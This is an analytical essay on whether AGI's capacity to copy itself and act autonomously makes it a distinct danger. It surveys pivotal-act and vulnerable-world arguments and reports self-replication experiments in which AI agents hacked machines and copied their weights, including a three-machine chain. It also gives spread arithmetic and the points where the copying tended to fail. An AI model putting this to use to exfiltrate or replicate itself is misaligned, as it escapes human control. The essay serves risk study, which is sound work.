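# Self-replication and autonomy: is AGI a different kind of danger from bombs and pathogens?

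## The claim and the argument it is meant to defend

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues other goals. A misaligned system can arise unintentionally because engineers do not write a modern AI model's goals directly. They train the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they intended.

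How much harm a misaligned system could do depends a good deal on whether it can act. A model that only answers questions does harm mainly through the people who use its answers. An agent is a model in a harness, which is software that lets it run commands, use tools and take many steps toward a goal. An agent's errors directly affect other computers, accounts and people.

Some writers on AI risk conclude that whoever first builds an aligned AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. Critics answer that the same reasoning would have justified seizing control of nuclear weapons, or of biology. Defenders reply that a misaligned AGI is a different kind of danger from a bomb or a pathogen, because it can copy itself, gather resources and act on its own. This reply makes several claims at once, and judging it requires knowing which step of the original argument it is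 meant to support.

### The proliferation argument

The usual source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The pieces of the argument lie scattered over the first few items of the list. Put in order, they come to four premises and a conclusion:

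1. The ability to build AGI spreads. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky reckons that two years after the leading builder becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
2. Some builder will fail to align it. A careful team can limit itself to weak, safe systems, but more teams will later have the means to build a stronger one, "and one of them will do so".
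3. One failure is enough for global disaster. Once a misaligned system is intelligent enough to be dangerous, running it "kills everybody on Earth", and nobody is left to make a second attempt.
4. Laws and treaties will not stop every builder. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the day when weaker ones succeed.
5. Therefore the first aligned AGI must stop the others. While few actors have AGI, one of them has to use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents the rest from building a misaligned one.

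Premise 3 matters more than its place in the list suggests. Yudkowsky expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In his view, most of the lethality comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". If people could survive a failed AGI, builders could learn from it, and premise 2 would lose much of its force too.

Premise 4 has an exception. Yudkowsky grants that restraint would work if progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He considers this a remote possibility, but anyone who thinks governments could bring it about by ordinary political means need not accept the conclusion.

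Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" with tiny machines that seek out the chips. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would take. He holds that no weak version exists, because anything powerful enough to stop every other AGI builder is also powerful enough to be dangerous.

The term "pivotal act" once had a wider sense. The glossary of LessWrong, a forum that carries much of this literature, defines it as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples shuts down nobody's project. In it, an AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, which gives them centuries to work on alignment. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalls hearing the term discussed only from 2020, with a surge after MIRI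 released a set of conversations in 2021. Raemon suspects that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. In the proliferation argument, the term has a narrower meaning, which is a single decisive action, usually taken with an aligned AI, that prevents anyone from building a dangerous AGI.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a more general version of the worry that does not depend on AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care.

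The illustration is an imagined history in which the physicist Leo Szilard found in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, would set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because other people would have worked it out, and governments could not have collected all the glass. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, but nobody knew that beforehand.

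The hypothesis itself reads as follows. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition is the present state of the world, which Bostrom describes by three features:

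- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, above all where national security is at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes several ways for a technology to be a black ball. It could make destruction too easy, as with the glass and battery, let powerful actors gain by striking first, lead a great many small actors to each do slight damage that adds up, or carry a hidden risk that nobody spots in time. In a note, he gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of bad incentives for powerful actors. The leading developer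 must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

Bostrom considers a general remedy, far stronger policing within states and far stronger governance between them, and he does not say whether its benefits would outweigh the danger of tyranny. But the paper also allows for something like a pivotal act. For the hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower grew dominant enough to impose a stabilizing scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. The proliferation argument can be read as a special case in which AGI is both the black ball and the source of the dominance.

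### Where bombs come in

Nuclear weapons met several of the premises. The ability to build them spread, as the Soviet Union showed by testing its own bomb four years after the war. Bostrom judges that it would have done so within another year or two even without its spies. Treaties have slowed the spread, but nine states now have nuclear weapons. Nobody could rule out that one of these states would be reckless.

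People drew the matching conclusion at the time. Dialogue Review describes two options the United States had while it alone had the bomb. It could threaten a first strike, and carry one out if necessary, to destroy the Soviet Union's capacity to build nuclear weapons, or it could use its monopoly to set up a world government with itself at the center. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive war, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann. Russell can also be partly credited with the premises, since the EA Forum's entry on the vulnerable world hypothesis cites an early expression of it in his 1945 address to the House of Lords, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

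The United States took neither course, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since. How much that proves is disputed. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also cites scholars who think the risk was always very low. If survival was luck, it does not refute Russell. But the critic doesn't need to refute him. An argument that would have supported a first strike on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s is missing something, and its defenders have to explain what makes AGI different.

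One candidate is how fast the technology spreads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that tens of firms and countries are developing AI, unlike nuclear weapons, and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers) adds that anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. Both points make premise 1 fit AI better than it fits bombs, but they do not explain why a single failure would kill everyone.

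That is premise 3, the premise that matters most to the reply. One bomb in the wrong hands destroys a city but leaves the rest of the world standing and forewarned. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In the first, they produce a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably escape. In the second, they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from one release, and civilization would probably fall within a few years. The people and the effort are the same in both cases, but the harm from one success spreads much further in the second.

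Defenders group AGI with biological agents, and then go further. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists ways in which nuclear weapons are the easier problem. They "don't make their own plans", and they are hard to replicate, since making one in a laboratory does not allow anyone to deploy 100,000 copies. But the remark about copies concerns whether an owner can easily copy a finished system, which is different from whether the system can copy itself. A song file, for example, is easy to copy but does not copy itself. The remark about plans concerns autonomy, which is a separate property from either kind of copying.

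The deaths in *AGI Ruin* do not come from copies of the AGI either. In its main example, the AGI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix them. The mixed proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds bacteria-sized machines that multiply using sunlight and air. The AGI's role is to plan and to get people to help.

### Joy's replicators and Kurzweil's viruses

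The contrast between a bomb and a thing that multiplies is older than the debate about pivotal acts. Its best-known statement is in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines from single molecules). "A bomb is blown up only once", wrote Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, "but one bot can become many".

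Joy said this of robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines alike. He contrasted all three with the weapons of the twentieth century, and so grouped engineered germs with intelligent robots. His other reasons for the distinction were that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely held information, while the new technologies would require only knowledge, and that companies would develop the new technologies for profit.

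He also made an exception that fits poorly with later uses of the argument. Joy had spent much of 25 years working on computer networks, and he regarded runaway copying there as a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or brings down a network. He feared copying that does damage in the physical world. An AGI is software, so by Joy's reasoning its ability to copy itself is not alarming by itself. The defender also has to show how the copies would reach beyond the network, and needs the other parts of the reply to do so.

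Joy wanted everyone to give up the most dangerous lines of research under a system of inspection, rather than have a responsible party develop the technology first. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions. He rejected protective shields, including a proposed swarm of molecular machines to police the others, because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

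The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had set off Joy's alarm, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that self-copying machines were feasible and dangerous, and he would have banned some designs (nanotechnologists later moved away from replicators). But he thought that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. He cited computer viruses as evidence that society can live with replicators. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks. An "immune system" developed in response, and Kurzweil put the damage at well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks, though he showed no calculation.

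He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that this helps his case. Because viruses are seldom deadly, he said, more people feel free to release them and everyone else is relaxed about defense. He expected the response to a lethal replicator to be "vastly more intense".

Kurzweil's point about effort is fair, but it assumes that defenders will have time to respond. Defenders against computer viruses could learn from many outbreaks because they survived every one. According to premise 3, a misaligned AGI would not allow this. The viruses of 2000 also stayed the same until a person changed them, so their record shows little about an opponent that looks for a way around each new defense. Kurzweil does establish the narrower point that copying itself across the world's computers is not enough to make one release of a thing a catastrophe.

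### Four properties

The claim that AGI "can copy itself and act on its own" combines at least four properties, which need to be considered separately because a thing can have one without the others.

Self-replication is making a working copy that can itself make further copies. For an AI model, this means copying its weights and harness to another computer and running them there. Resource acquisition is obtaining the computers, money or accounts needed to keep running and to grow. Strategic agency is choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal, and changing plans when others resist. The last property is needing no person after release for maintenance, repair or decisions about what to do next.

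The table compares these with five cases. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone having to open a file. The entries for AGI are the reply's claims.

| | Copies itself | Acquires resources | Strategic agency | Needs no person after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | No | No | No, only its owner has it | No, each further explosion takes another bomb and another decision |
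| Pathogen stockpile | No, while it stays in storage | No | No | No, someone must keep it and release it |
| Released pathogen | Yes | Only from the bodies it infects | No, it evolves but does not plan | Yes |
| Ordinary computer worm | Yes | Only machines with the flaw it exploits | No, it follows a fixed program | Mostly, though a person must rewrite it once defenders close the flaw |
| Misaligned AGI | Yes, if it can reach its weights and enough computers | Yes, of many kinds | Yes | Yes, once it can do without human power stations and chip factories |

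The two pathogen rows explain some of the confusion over biology. A critic who compares AGI to "biology" may mean stored samples, which governments can guard much as they guard plutonium, or an epidemic, which they cannot. The reply is strong against the comparison with stored samples. But copying does not distinguish AGI from an epidemic, and strategic agency is the only column in which AGI differs from every other row.

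The last cell in the table depends on a large assumption, that an AGI could keep running without the people who replace worn-out chips and run the grid. *AGI Ruin* asserts that it would not be hard for a sufficiently powerful system to make itself independent of human infrastructure, and gives molecular machinery as the example. A reader who doubts that example has reason to doubt the cell too.

### Three tests for the reply

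For each property, the defender has to answer three questions.

To judge whether this is true of AI, it helps to separate capability, what a system can do when told to, from propensity, what it tends to do without being told. An AI that can copy itself on command but never does so otherwise is dangerous mainly in the hands of whoever gives the command, which makes it more like a weapon than the reply allows. Design also matters, because if makers can leave a property out without giving up much, that property belongs to some AGIs and not to AGI as such.

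The property may not be unique to AI. If a released pathogen also has it, the defender has answered the critic about bombs but conceded the point about biology. The defender must then either accept that someone should have seized control of the world's biological laboratories or rely on a property that pathogens lack.

The four properties bear on premise 3. Even if they fully established it, the argument's conclusion would still depend on premise 4 and on the claim that a pivotal act would work, and both need separate support. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes the danger of spreading AGI seriously but doubts that the first AGI would perform a pivotal act. If progress is gradual, that AGI could not melt the world's chips. It would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their computers and then watch for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and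 the people in charge might not have the nerve to try.

The proposed remedy is an AGI strong enough to stop everyone else from building one, and it too would be able to copy itself, gather resources, plan around resistance and carry on without help. The outcome would depend entirely on whether its makers had aligned it correctly. Yudkowsky himself compares such a machine to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the features that keep it safe.

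## Experiments on AI systems that copy themselves

Copying is easier to test than the other three properties. Researchers can give an AI agent one computer, tell it to copy itself to another, and check whether the second computer runs a working model. Several groups did this between 2024 and 2026, on increasingly difficult tasks. The experiments measured capability. Because a person either told each system to copy itself or built it for that purpose, they don't show whether an AI would copy itself unasked.

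### What a copy consists of

A model's weights do nothing by themselves. A working copy of an AI agent has four parts:

- The weights. For Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 122 billion weights, the file takes up about 119 gigabytes.
- Software that loads the weights onto a computer's chips and produces text from them, which engineers call running inference.
- The harness.
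- The prompt, the written instruction that gives the agent its task. Without one, the copy sits idle until somebody types something.

The agent has to find another computer, get access to run programs on it, set up the model there, and start the copy on the same task. It could get access by renting the computer, though most of the experiments involve break-ins. Setting up the model can be hard because computers differ in their chips, memory, operating systems and installed software. People who install models at home often spend hours fixing errors, and many of the failed attempts in these experiments failed at this stage.

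Self-replication, as defined earlier, requires a copy that can make further copies. An agent that installs a working model on a second computer and then stops has made a copy, but it has not shown that the copy can make another. Several of the best-known success rates count such copies as successes.

Whether an agent can copy itself also depends on whether its model's weights are public. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet, so an agent that runs on one of these models has no access to the file it would need to copy. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights, and that copying becomes possible only when the model can act on a computer that stores them. An agent that runs on an open-weight model does not face this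 obstacle, because anyone may download the weights.

Some systems can spread without copying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a few text files define the agent and an outside model does the reasoning. According to the essay, such an agent only has to copy the text files, but it depends more on outside resources, and the company that supplies the model could cut it off. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and does not expect it to threaten human survival. Copying the text files would not move a misaligned AGI off its makers' servers, so the proliferation argument depends on systems that copy their own weights.

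### Testing the parts, then the whole

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began with the separate skills a model needs to copy itself. In 2025 its researchers Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of storage, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

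Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though all were improving quickly. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They did worse at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access afterwards. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to place copies of itself across a network, and the researchers then checked whether a copy could do the same job.

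The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. Ten tries is generous for an agent that has to avoid notice. AISI itself warned that passing every part would not prove that a model could do the whole job. For example, an agent that completes each of four independent stages 80 percent of the time will complete all four only about 41 percent of the time.

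Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested a larger part of self-replication in a single task. In 2024 they reported that when two open-weight models were told to copy themselves, one produced a separate running copy in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent. In 2025 they extended the test to 32 systems, and 11 succeeded.

The Fudan group reported a 90 percent success rate, while the RepliBench group, a few months later, saw no credible threat, because the two tested different things. The Fudan agents already had the weights. They also had direct access to the machine that would receive the copy, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. RepliBench also tested whether a model could obtain its weights and keep control of a machine for long periods. The Fudan trials showed that fairly small models could handle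 installation, but left open how an agent would gain access to the second machine.

### Breaking in first

In experiments by Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade, the agent had to gain access to the target machine on its own. Each run used two isolated environments on a server with GPUs. One held the agent, a set of weights and the software to run them. The other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted a single weakness. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt to break in, take control of the machine and set up a working copy there, then left it to work without help. Across more than a thousand runs, they varied the weakness, the wording of the prompt and the software.

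The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered when queried, whether or not it could make another copy. They left out runs in which the model refused the task. The table gives both their success rate and the rate with refusals included.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes among runs without refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
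| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
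| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Which rate to use depends on the danger in question. The rate that excludes refusals is the relevant one for someone who wants to release a self-copying agent, because that person can reword the prompt until the model complies, or retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses. Neither rate applies to an AI that nobody told to copy itself.

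The second column of the table matters more than the 81 percent that drew attention. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers placed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B on the first machine and had the closed models copy those. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore showed that it is good at installing Qwen on another machine. That machine ended up running Qwen3.5-122B, which made a working copy of itself in only 19 percent of attempts. After the first step, any further copying would depend on the weaker model's skill, and none of the copies would contain Claude. Air and colleagues reasonably use the closed models' results to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they catch up.

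The 81 percent figure is also based on only 36 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 90 percent. Even the low end is far above anything the earlier Claude models achieved. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered the speed of improvement the new part. The table supports that view, and stronger models have come out since.

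Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8, got the software to start in 4 and had a copy that answered in 2. Claude Opus 4.5 also took control every time and moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only 6 of its copies answered. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. All three models broke in almost every time, so most of the gain came from getting better at moving a very large file, installing software and fixing what went wrong. Server administrators do this work routinely, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving their models at it.

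Most of Qwen3.5-122B's failures came at a different point, after the break-in. The researchers had the open-weight models hand over to a second agent at that stage to save working memory. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs, but the second agent started work in only 15 of those, and 9 ended with a working copy. According to Air and colleagues, failures after the handover usually came from an agent running out of working memory or a file transfer taking too long. If so, better software around the same model would raise the success rate. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often, though it is less than a quarter of the size and runs on a single data-center GPU.

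### Copies that made copies

To test whether a copy could carry on, Air and colleagues saved the state of machines that an agent had taken over, then directed the copies on those machines at new targets with different weaknesses. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second step and 6 of 94 at the third. The researchers' own software launched most of these runs. In a stricter version, the agent had to start its successor itself. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs, and Qwen3.6-35B did so in 1 of 16.

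In the most striking result, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again until they stopped the chain. The model broke into the American machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was running and able to continue when the researchers stopped it.

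This was full self-replication, with the model copying its own weights at every step. However, one successful chain does not establish a success rate. The rates in the staged runs suggest that most such attempts by a model of this generation would have failed at some step.

Unlike an ordinary computer worm, which depends on one known flaw, the agent found and used a different weakness in each of the three machines in the chain. The prompt described none of these weaknesses. Kurzweil's comparison with the viruses of 2000 does not cover this kind of program.

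The researchers made the task much easier than it would be outside the experiment. Each target had one simple weakness and no other defenses, such as software that detects intruders or limits repeated attempts. The web applications stored the login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. The prompt gave the agent the name of its target, and the researchers had set up each machine so that this name led to the next machine in the chain. Every target had a GPU large enough to run the model. Nobody tried to detect or remove the copies.

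Air and colleagues reply that skill at breaking in is advancing separately, and that their experiment shows what happens after a successful break-in. That description is fair, and it means the rates in the table apply to a vulnerable machine that somebody has already found. Few machines on the internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle in practice, which they did not test, would be finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable.

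### Worms that think on the machines they take

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by one of the founders of Anthropic, describes a prototype worm that carries its own AI models. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built it by combining open-weight models with a purpose-built harness. The worm uses the models to break into computers, then uses their GPUs to run the models and work out how to reach more computers. The owners of the captured machines pay for the computing, and because the worm doesn't depend on an AI company's service, no company can stop it from spreading by closing an account.

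This worm and Palisade's chain both need machines with GPUs, which limits where they could spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. Their study combines several experiments that press reports tended to treat as one.

Zhou and Freeman began by testing capacity. They bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes at about $55 each, networked them, and split a Google model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a hundred-word answer would take nearly six minutes. The test shows that such devices can hold a fairly capable model. It did not test self-copying, because the researchers divided the model among the boxes themselves.

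In another experiment, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, had to get a second model of similar size working on nine types of unfamiliar computer, from small hobbyist boards to powerful desktop machines. It succeeded on eight. An ordinary worm cannot do this, because its author has to prepare it for each type of machine in advance.

The experiment closest to self-replication used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. Starting from one machine, an agent had to find the others, get into them, transfer a model, install it, confirm that it worked and continue from there. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account on a Chinese financial news site, reports that it reached seven in the remaining trial. No other open-weight model in the study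 completed the full cycle. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the main weaknesses of this experiment. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent hardly had to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. The machines were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and directed the spread from there. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model from Meta, on each machine.

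The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the objections that followed. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had set them up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter at The Register made similar complaints. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when a capability arrives.

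Kurtzer is right that this was not self-replication in the strict sense, because the model that did the work never moved, and switching off one server would have ended the spread. He is nearly right that it was not hacking, since the port was open. His complaint about agency is harder to defend. People gave the models their task, but the models diagnosed errors on hardware nobody had prepared them for and worked out for themselves how to get a working installation. Earlier malware could not adapt in this way to a varied population of cheap devices.

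The warning in the study's title depends on a forecast. Cheap devices can run models of up to about 30 billion weights, though slowly, and GLM-5.2 can direct the copying. A replicator that runs entirely on cheap devices would need a model that is small enough to fit on them and can also direct the copying. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate and add that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

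Palisade's results give the forecast some support. Qwen3.6-27B is under the limit of 30 billion parameters and had already completed a chain in May 2026, although it had a data-center GPU at each step and a different kind of target. Slow speed counts against the forecast. At 0.39 tokens a second, an agent that had to write 50,000 tokens to break in and install a copy would need about a day and a half, assuming nobody switched off a machine during that time.

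A single cheap device has little room for a model either. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a Google model with 1 billion weights on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It passed six of eight simple checks. One failure was a command to switch on a garage light not on the list of devices it was allowed to control. A version four times as large would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. This was one evening's test on one board, but it suggests why Zhou and Freeman had to pool fifteen boxes to run a model worth copying.

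In the study, Zhou and Freeman write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Such a system would have to find its own targets, break into machines that nobody had left open, install its own weights there, and repeat this while the owners tried to remove it. In Palisade's chain, the system did install its own weights. The Anthropic experiment included a search for targets, but only among eight machines on a closed network, and neither experiment included a defender trying to stop the system.

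The experiments also leave out the step that matters most for a misaligned AGI built by a leading company, which would first have to get its weights off well-guarded servers. RepliBench has tasks on that skill, but Palisade avoided the problem by supplying weights that were already public. An AGI whose makers published its weights would not face the problem. So the earlier table's claim that an AGI can copy itself if it can reach its weights and enough computers now has good evidence for open-weight models and much less for closed ones.

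### Exact copies and changed ones

When an agent copies a file of weights, the copy is exact. Hintze, who studies artificial life, argues that a model that spreads this way replicates but cannot evolve, because evolution needs differences that offspring inherit. Hintze looked for other ways a language model could reproduce and tested some of them.

In the simplest experiment, a very small model writes out a short program that builds a new model and trains it to write out the same program. Hintze calls the program a genome because it is both the instructions for building the offspring and the text the offspring inherits. The smallest working version was 1,791 bytes long and produced models with about 1.2 million weights, roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of Qwen3.5-122B. An ordinary computer program ran the genomes and trained the models, a role like the environment's for a living thing.

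Hintze followed one line for three generations and took 20 offspring from each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest contained errors, and every error was fatal, because almost any change to a short program stops it from working. When Hintze added comments (text that the computer ignores) to the program, some errors survived and passed to the next generation. In further experiments, selection improved such lines.

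Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the genomes. Hintze then asked other models to write one, describing only what the environment would do with it. Five of nine leading models wrote a genome that replicated and whose offspring also replicated. Two of seven medium-sized open-weight models did the same, but none of the eighteen smaller models that Hintze ran locally did. The only refusal came when Anthropic's content filter blocked the direct request to Claude Opus 5.5.

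These replicators can do nothing except replicate. If a model has other abilities, the parent also has to train the child in them, which takes much more computation. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models. The child inherited the genome almost exactly but only part of the parent's knowledge, and the training took billions of tokens and days of GPU time. Hintze concludes that large models cannot currently reproduce this way, for both technical and economic reasons. If a large model spread, it would do so by copying its file, and each copy would start with the same weights.

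Later copies can avoid the mistakes of earlier ones even when their weights are identical. In a further test by Zhou and Freeman, an agent that got stuck while installing a model left its notes and error messages to a fresh agent with the same weights. 华尔街见闻 reports that the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent over six generations. Letting it consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did not help, because the small model could not produce useful questions. The notes were ordinary text, tiny compared with the gigabytes of weights, and any copy could pass them on.

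## What decides whether copies multiply or die out

Palisade's chain ended after three copies because the researchers stopped it. On the open internet, whether the chain grew or died out would have depended on how many new copies each copy made, on average, before somebody removed it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, or R, and the same arithmetic works for germs, computer worms and AI agents.

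### Attempts times success

For a program that spreads by breaking into computers, R is a product of two numbers:

R = (attempts a copy makes before removal) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

Suppose 1 percent of attempts succeed. If a copy makes 50 attempts before somebody removes it, R is 0.5. A thousand copies leave about 500 successors, those leave about 250, and the population dies out. If a copy makes 200 attempts, R is 2, and a thousand copies become about 2,000 and then 4,000. The program is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second its copies multiply because each makes four times as many attempts.

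If each copy makes R new copies on average, one starting copy has an average of R^k descendants in the kth generation. When R is below 1, the whole family, including the first copy, averages 1/(1 − R) members, which is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9.

Copies can multiply even if most attempts fail. When Qwen3.5-122B had to start its own successor, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, so a copy would need 16 attempts on average to replace itself. Air and colleagues put the time per copy at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder. At an hour per attempt, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days and produce about 15 new copies, which would make R about 15.

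That number is much too high for the real internet, because every attempt in the experiment began with a machine that the researchers had made vulnerable and equipped with a large GPU. If only one machine in a thousand were like that, the same 240 attempts would give an R of 0.015. An agent could reject most unsuitable machines in far less than an hour, so the true figure might be well above that. But a running model takes up most of an expensive GPU, so the owner might notice it long before the tenth day, which would lower R. These unknowns change R by a factor of hundreds, so they matter more than whether the success rate is 6 or 33 percent.

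A nuclear bomb has an R of zero because its explosion leaves no new bombs. The same arithmetic applies to the chain reaction inside the bomb. Each nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, and the reaction grows if, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus. It ends in about a millionth of a second, when the fuel flies apart. In these terms, Joy contrasts bombs, which have an R of zero, with bots that have an R above 1. A bot with an R of 0.5 also makes copies, but they eventually die out.

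### Luck among the first copies

Even when R is above 1, a line of copies can die out early through bad luck. If each copy makes many independent attempts, each with a small chance of success, its number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k successors is e^(−R) R^k / k!.

Let q be the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. That happens if the first copy leaves no successors, or if it leaves k of them and all k of their lines die out, which has a chance of q^k. Averaging q^k over the Poisson distribution gives

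q = exp(R(q − 1))

One solution is always q = 1. When R is 1 or less, it is the only solution between 0 and 1, so extinction is certain. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the chance of extinction.

| R | Chance that one line dies out | Chance that ten independent lines all die out | Share of attempts that defenders must block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | None |
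| 1.2 | 69% | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | About 1 in 8 million | 50% |
| 5 | 0.7% | Practically zero | 80% |

A line of copies is most likely to die out at the start. At R = 2, the first copy has a 13.5 percent chance of leaving no successors, which accounts for about two thirds of the line's total risk of extinction. Once a few dozen copies are running, bad luck alone will almost never end the line.

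The second row is relevant to the proliferation argument, which is that many builders will create many chances for a release. At R = 1.2, the copies from a single release die out more often than not, while ten releases almost guarantee that at least one line survives. At R = 0.5, ten releases produce about 20 copies in all and then die out. A larger number of careless builders therefore makes an outbreak much more likely when R is a little above 1, but the copies still die out when R is below 1.

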